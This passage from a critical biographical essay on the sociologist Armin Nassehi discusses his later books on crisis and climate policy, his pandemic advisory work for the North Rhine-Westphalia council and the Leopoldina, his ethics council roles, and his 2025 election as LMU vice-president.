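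Nassehi might have chosen the blackout as an example himself, since a measure that is right by one criterion does damage by another. But it weakens the premise of *Unbehagen*. If every remedy causes trouble elsewhere, then societies are not merely failing to carry out a known solution, and some of their hesitation may be good judgement.

Friedrich is also sceptical about Nassehi's long discussion of China, which Nassehi thought had managed the pandemic much better than the West. Friedrich argues that infection and death figures may be the wrong measure, and that Nassehi left out China's climate policy. The comparison has looked much weaker since December 2022, when the Chinese government abandoned most of its restrictions within weeks, after street protests, and the virus spread through the population.

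The wish for a theory of the crisis was widespread in these years. The review essay *Die Zeit in Gedanken erfasst, die Lage auf den Begriff gebracht* discusses *Unbehagen* alongside four other books, including one by the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The five books reach widely different conclusions and, according to the essay's abstract, leave open whether Western societies have real grounds for feeling that they are in an existential crisis.

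In "Muster" Nassehi complained that people talk about society without asking what they mean by the word. *Gesellschaftliche Grundbegriffe* ("Basic Concepts of Society", 2023) is an almost 400-page glossary of words used this way in public speech. Its title plays on *Geschichtliche Grundbegriffe*, a famous German dictionary of historical concepts. Kumkar (2023) begins his review, *Serviceleistung Ordnungsruf* ("Call to Order as a Service"), with a joke from his student days in Göttingen. A taxi driver asks a sociologist where he wants to go, and the sociologist replies that it doesn't matter, because he is needed everywhere. The joke suits Nassehi, who has written taxi stories himself.

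### "Kritik der großen Geste" and the climate

*Kritik der großen Geste* ("Critique of the Grand Gesture", 2024) is an essay in sixteen short chapters, with hardly any references. Nassehi uses "grand gesture" to mean the call to rebuild society quickly and from top to bottom, usually in the name of a "we" that must finally come to its senses. Gerald Wagner, who reviewed the book in the FAZ (2024), writes that Nassehi is annoyed that church leaders, journalists, activists and intellectuals all speak as if they could address everyone at once and frighten them into acting together. No such collective exists, and Nassehi admits that sociologists cannot speak for it either.

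His second reason is inertia. People rely on routines that have worked, and even strong pressure, such as accelerating global warming, does not automatically change them. Heide (2025) quotes his reply to critics of society who like to say that everything could be different: "Es könnte keineswegs alles anders sein" (by no means could everything be different). By Nassehi's account, the media kept the drama of climate change out of sight during Angela Merkel's chancellorship. He thinks they have since made crises more visible, but seeing a problem does not by itself give people new routines.

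He proposes small steps as a way of achieving something. In climate policy he distinguishes conflicts over distribution, such as wage disputes, in which the parties divide something between them, from conflicts of goals. He thinks democratic politicians tend to treat every conflict as one over distribution, and that this is their greatest mistake. He sees the climate crisis as a conflict of goals, about which energy source industry can run on if it is to become carbon neutral. He argues that supplying this energy takes inventions and a more productive economy, not moderation and sacrifice, so he warns that a recession is the worst time for the climate. He wants governments to support innovation without fixing its results in advance, and to abolish the debt brake, the limit on public borrowing in the German constitution. "Climate Targets Are Not Enough", an article he published in 2020, takes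 a similar line, and its summary in Green European Journal recommends strategic partnerships over the classical tools of policy.

A coal-burning steelworks illustrates what he may have in mind. A legal target can require the company to cut emissions, but it doesn't supply the hydrogen it needs to replace coal, and customers may buy cheaper steel abroad. The government could promise to cover the extra cost for some years if an energy company builds the pipeline and a car maker agrees to buy the steel. Each partner would then have a reason to take part that makes sense by its own criteria, much as Nassehi's idea of translation requires.

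Heide finds the distinction between the two conflicts promising but complains that Nassehi never explains what makes something a conflict of goals, beyond being more complex and not mainly about resources. In practice the two are hard to separate. Even if everybody agrees that houses should have cleaner heating, a pensioner with an old house may ask who will pay for it. Taxpayers fund the subsidy for the steelworks, or later taxpayers do if the state borrows the money. A government that ignores the question of who pays is likely to lose the support it needs for the next small step.

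Heide traces the gap to the theory, in which society consists of communication and groups that fight over their interests hardly appear. He notes the absence of economic inequality and of media owners, who may have an agenda of their own. He also thinks that Nassehi overrates stability, since digital technology has transformed work within a few decades and values have become much more liberal. Nassehi could answer that the computer spread because it suited existing structures, and that nobody planned the transformation. This answer works well for technology but less well for changes such as women's rights, where organised groups campaigned for decades and got much of what they demanded.

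Whether Nassehi defends the existing order is a separate question. The title of a 2021 Soziopolis review of *Unbehagen*, *Appell zur Gewöhnung an die evolutionär vibrierende Gesellschaft*, describes the book as an appeal to get used to society as it is, vibrating and evolving. Wagner hears a defiant "nevertheless" in the later book and does not think Nassehi recommends giving up. But he observes that Nassehi makes up for his doubts about political steering with great confidence in business, science and technology. Wagner compares this to a climate-friendly version of Marx's hope of unleashing the productive forces, and says this way of thinking has long been known as liberalism.

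The charge of conservatism does not quite fit Nassehi, because abolishing the debt brake is an odd demand for a defender of the status quo. A more serious difficulty is that, while he may be right that societies change in small steps, nothing in his theory implies that the steps will come fast enough to keep up with global warming. Large political steps are also possible. In March 2025 the German parliament changed the constitution within a few weeks to loosen the debt brake for defence and allow a fund of 500 billion euros for infrastructure and the climate. As Nassehi would expect, the vote did not itself build any power lines, but fewer would be built without the money.

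## Advisory bodies, prizes and the LMU vice-presidency, to 2026

Although Nassehi doubts that governments can steer society, he has often advised them. He took up most of his influential posts in 2020, when the pandemic forced ministers to weigh infections against schooling, business and civil liberties within days. His theory seems well suited to such a situation, and that April he signed two sets of recommendations for handling it within three days.

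### The Corona council in Düsseldorf

In spring 2020, Armin Laschet, then premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, appointed Nassehi to a twelve-member expert council on the coronavirus. Nassehi was its only professor of sociology, and Hendrik Streeck was its only virologist. The state government's membership list, *Expertenrat Corona des Ministerpräsidenten des Landes Nordrhein-Westfalen*, also includes a former constitutional judge, two economists, the head of a polling institute, a Deutsche Telekom executive and the manager of a Catholic social service in Cologne.

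The twelve-member Expertenrat Corona published its first statement, *Weg in eine verantwortungsvolle Normalität* ("The Way to a Responsible Normality"), on 11 April 2020, almost three weeks after nationwide contact restrictions began. The council proposed reopening public life step by step, without fixed dates. Shops could open earlier than discos, and football crowds would have to wait. The members expected new waves of infection and wanted authorities to respond quickly and locally, reversing steps where necessary. They also called for up to 500,000 tests a day, about ten times Germany's capacity, which the national academy of sciences had just put at a little over 350,000 a week.

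Much of the reasoning is familiar from Nassehi's books, and he would have agreed with all of it, but the economists on the council had their own reasons to make these arguments. The members wrote that medically necessary measures can do great economic harm, which can in turn make people ill, so it was wrong to treat the economy and health as opposing interests. They also warned that the state could not fine-tune the reopening, and rejected both a planned economy and "the social technology of the 1970s". A car plant cannot restart on a minister's order if a supplier abroad is still closed and half the workers are at home with their children.

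The statement ends with a note that Laschet and his deputy, Joachim Stamp, took part in the deliberations. Laschet was then publicly arguing for an early easing of restrictions and running for the CDU leadership. The council was open about his presence and stressed that democratic institutions had to decide. Still, readers cannot tell how much the premier influenced the twelve independent members in reaching a view that suited him.

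In its second statement, on 4 May, the council recommended monitoring the crisis with economic and social indicators as well as epidemiological and medical ones, according to Landesregierung Nordrhein-Westfalen's *More proportionality and a broader perspective* (2020). These indicators would show both the infections avoided and the lessons lost when schools closed. This is a practical way to show ministers what they might overlook, although they would still have to judge how many lost lessons an avoided infection is worth.

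The council became more critical as the pandemic went on. In January 2021 nine of its members, including Nassehi, wrote that the problem on the ground was often a lack of leadership, technical competence and rigour rather than of good intentions (Grünewald, Höffe and colleagues 2021). A year into the pandemic, in Expertenrat Corona's *Freiheit in der kontrollierten Pandemie* ("Freedom in the Controlled Pandemic"), the council welcomed the aim of very low infection rates but thought it unrealistic for the coming months. It preferred cautious, protected openings to repeated lockdowns. A third wave spread that spring, and in April the federal parliament imposed uniform restrictions by law.

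The council's forecast for the following autumn was more accurate. Before the summer of 2021, while infections were falling fast, the Expertenrat Corona warned in *Das Coronavirus als Teil unserer Lebenswirklichkeit begreifen* that they would probably rise again, however successful the vaccination campaign was. They did, and by late November the national academy was demanding clear and consistent measures "at once".

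From 2020 to 2022 Nassehi also sat on a Bavarian health ministry panel on fighting the pandemic in long-term care. Banning visitors from care homes could protect residents from infection, but it could also leave them to die alone. The Düsseldorf council had accepted that such bans, along with regular testing, might remain necessary, but insisted on the residents' right to decide for themselves. Nassehi knew the subject well, having worked on the care of the dying since the early 1990s.

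### The Leopoldina's third statement

In 2020 Nassehi joined the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, which elects leading researchers as members and advises politicians and the public. Its *Ad-hoc-Stellungnahmen zur Coronavirus-Pandemie* (2020) collects the three statements it published that spring and lists the contributors to each. In the first, on 21 March, the academy supported a shutdown of about three weeks. In the second, on 3 April, it recommended masks, more testing and a contact-tracing app. Doctors and virologists dominated the working groups for these two statements, and Nassehi belonged to neither group.

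Nassehi was one of the 26 members of the third group, which dealt with the psychological, social, legal, educational and economic side of the crisis. The group published Leopoldina's *Coronavirus-Pandemie* (2020) on 13 April, two days after the statement from Düsseldorf. The academy does not say who wrote individual passages, but one reads very much like his work. According to this passage, conflicts between goals reflect functional differentiation as well as people's different interests. This differentiation makes modern society capable in each field but hard for politicians to coordinate.

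The passage then applies the same idea to scientific advice. Each discipline considers only the part of society that it studies, so governments need procedures for weighing different kinds of knowledge against each other more than they need further expert knowledge. This is unusual and useful advice for a group of experts to give a government. The group said little about the procedures, except that politicians should disclose how they weigh things up and should consider people with less power to make themselves heard.

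The group gave much more specific advice on children. It recommended reopening primary schools as soon as possible, starting with the oldest pupils, in groups of no more than 15. Five- and six-year-olds could return to nursery in groups of five at most. For younger children, nurseries should offer only emergency care until the summer holidays, because small children cannot keep their distance. The group asked for flexible working hours and financial support for their parents, but its recommendations still left many families without regular childcare for months.

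The proposal angered many working parents, and critics pointed out that only two of the group's 26 members were women. In the FAZ, Jürgen Kaube complained of platitudes and cheap demands. That is true of some of the appeals in the text, but hardly of the rules for nurseries. The criticism of the membership is more serious, because the group had itself asked decision-makers to include the perspectives of those affected and had noted that the extra childcare fell mainly on women.

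On 15 April Angela Merkel and the state premiers agreed to let smaller shops reopen and to bring back the first school classes from 4 May. Nurseries continued to offer only emergency care. The agreement matched much of the academy's advice but gave priority to pupils with exams, including the oldest, whom the academy considered best able to learn from home. School ministers had to issue certificates that summer and followed the parts of the advice that helped them do so.

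### Ethics councils and prizes

Since 2020 Nassehi has been deputy chair of the Bavarian Ethics Council, which advises the state government and is appointed by it. In February 2021 the Bavarian cabinet removed one of the council's members, the business ethicist Christoph Lütge, after he publicly criticised the lockdown.

The German Ethics Council, which Nassehi joined in 2024, has a stronger position. The president of the Bundestag appoints its members, of whom there are up to 26, half proposed by parliament and half by the federal government. The council chooses many of its own subjects and publishes opinions on medicine, technology and society, which politicians are free to ignore. *Mensch und Maschine* ("Humans and Machines"), its long opinion on artificial intelligence, appeared in 2023, before he joined. Nassehi's research on hospital ethics committees should make him realistic about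 what such opinions can do. Members may take a year or more to agree on a text, and an official who took no part in their discussions then has to turn it into a bill that can pass.

Nassehi had a more direct influence on decisions within sociology through the German Research Foundation (DFG), Germany's main public funder of research. According to his LMU Munich CV, he sat on the DFG's review board for the social sciences from 2016 to 2024. Such boards assess applications and recommend which projects to fund. He has also belonged to the European Academy of Sciences and Arts since 2017.

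Nassehi's three prizes all recognise his work with people outside sociology. IDIZEM, a centre for intercultural dialogue in Munich, gave him its Dialogue Prize in 2012. The German Sociological Association honoured him in 2018 for outstanding contributions to the public impact of sociology. In 2021 he received the Schader Prize, which a foundation in Darmstadt awards to social scientists whose research and exchange with practitioners help to solve social problems.

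### Vice-president in Munich

Nassehi joined LMU's senate and university council in 2009, long before he became the university's vice-president. In 2023 he became chair of the senate and deputy chair of the council. The council consists of the ten senators and ten external members, and elects the university's leadership.

On 23 July 2025 this council unanimously elected nine vice-presidents, including Nassehi, all proposed by the incoming president, Matthias Tschöp. The term runs from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2031 (LMU 2025). Nassehi is responsible for law, economics and social science, where he oversees research, teaching and the appointment of professors. He is also one of Tschöp's two deputies. Tschöp wants the university to be more active in public debate and to work more across disciplines, and Nassehi has experience of both.

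The post is nevertheless a new kind of work for him. He may have to tell the lawyers that a vacant professorship will go to the economists and then meet the lawyers again the following week, whereas an adviser can leave after explaining to a minister why two goals conflict.

Nassehi took leave from his chair for the new office. The leave ended his 27 years of teaching in the department, and Jasmin Siri stood in for him in the winter term of 2025/26 (LMU, 2025). He will be 71 when his term as vice-president ends, so he is unlikely to return to regular teaching.

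### What becomes of advice

A year after taking office, Nassehi gave an interview on the public role of scientists to Wissenschaft im Dialog, a science communication organisation that had invited him as keynote speaker at its annual conference. In *Ich bin ein großer Skeptiker des Konzepts des gesellschaftlichen Zusammenhalts* (Menhart 2026) ("I am a great sceptic of the concept of social cohesion"), he argues that scientific knowledge never simply passes into politics, business or family life, because those who receive it use it according to their own logic. Politicians, he says, do not care how he justifies a finding, only whether it suits them. He knows climate researchers who are stunned that governments have all the results and do not act on them.

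Nassehi calls many expectations about the "translatability" of science rather naive. In *Die letzte Stunde der Wahrheit* he had wanted critics to become translators, but he had never promised that a translation would arrive unchanged, and in the interview he puts more emphasis on what gets lost. As an example, he describes a meeting shortly after the pandemic where scientists discussed how to win public trust. One suggested telling people more clearly when a researcher has a high h-index, a measure of publications and citations that hardly anyone outside universities has heard of.

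Nassehi thinks science has still not recovered from the pandemic, when a large audience watched researchers doubt and contradict each other. This is normal in science, but it unsettled some people and enraged others. Menhart objected that surveys had found very high trust in science at that time. Nassehi accepted the data but replied that small groups are often the loudest, and that scientists feel under enormous pressure although their reputation is fairly good. His reply is plausible, but it changes his claim, because hostility from a determined minority is a different problem from a general loss of authority.

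He also criticizes his fellow professors, who he says sometimes speak with more certainty than their knowledge allows. He is annoyed by people who use their scientific reputation to talk about politics or economics, and he tries to make sure that every sentence he says in public could stand up to scientific scrutiny.

The statements of April 2020 do not always meet this standard. In Düsseldorf he signed a call for an open debate on lowering business taxes. The Leopoldina group suggested considering the complete abolition of the solidarity surcharge, a tax on income, and wanted to keep the debt brake. Four years later, Nassehi proposed abolishing the debt brake. Economists in both groups could defend such positions with their own research, but a sociologist could not. Nassehi might answer that a joint text is a compromise and that nobody can join an interdisciplinary council and sign only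 the paragraphs from his own field. That is true, but it means his rule works much less well for joint statements than for what he says alone.

From 2018 to 2022 Nassehi belonged to an advisory group on social cohesion ("Gesellschaftlicher Zusammenhalt") that served Winfried Kretschmann, the Green premier of Baden-Württemberg. He had doubted the concept since at least 1997, when he argued that modern societies do not need an overall bond. It was reasonable for him to advise on a concept he doubted, and Kretschmann may have learned more from him than from another adviser who believed in it.

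This view is harder to reconcile with the first statement of the Expertenrat Corona, which declared that the population had grown together into a "Schicksalsgemeinschaft", a community of fate. A year later, in *Unbehagen*, Nassehi treated hopes of this kind as an illusion. He may have changed his mind as the crisis dragged on, or put up with a phrase that others wanted. The Expertenrat's statement also warned that polarisation could follow the first wave of solidarity, which was closer to his own thinking. By August 2020 tens of thousands of people were demonstrating in Berlin against the restrictions.
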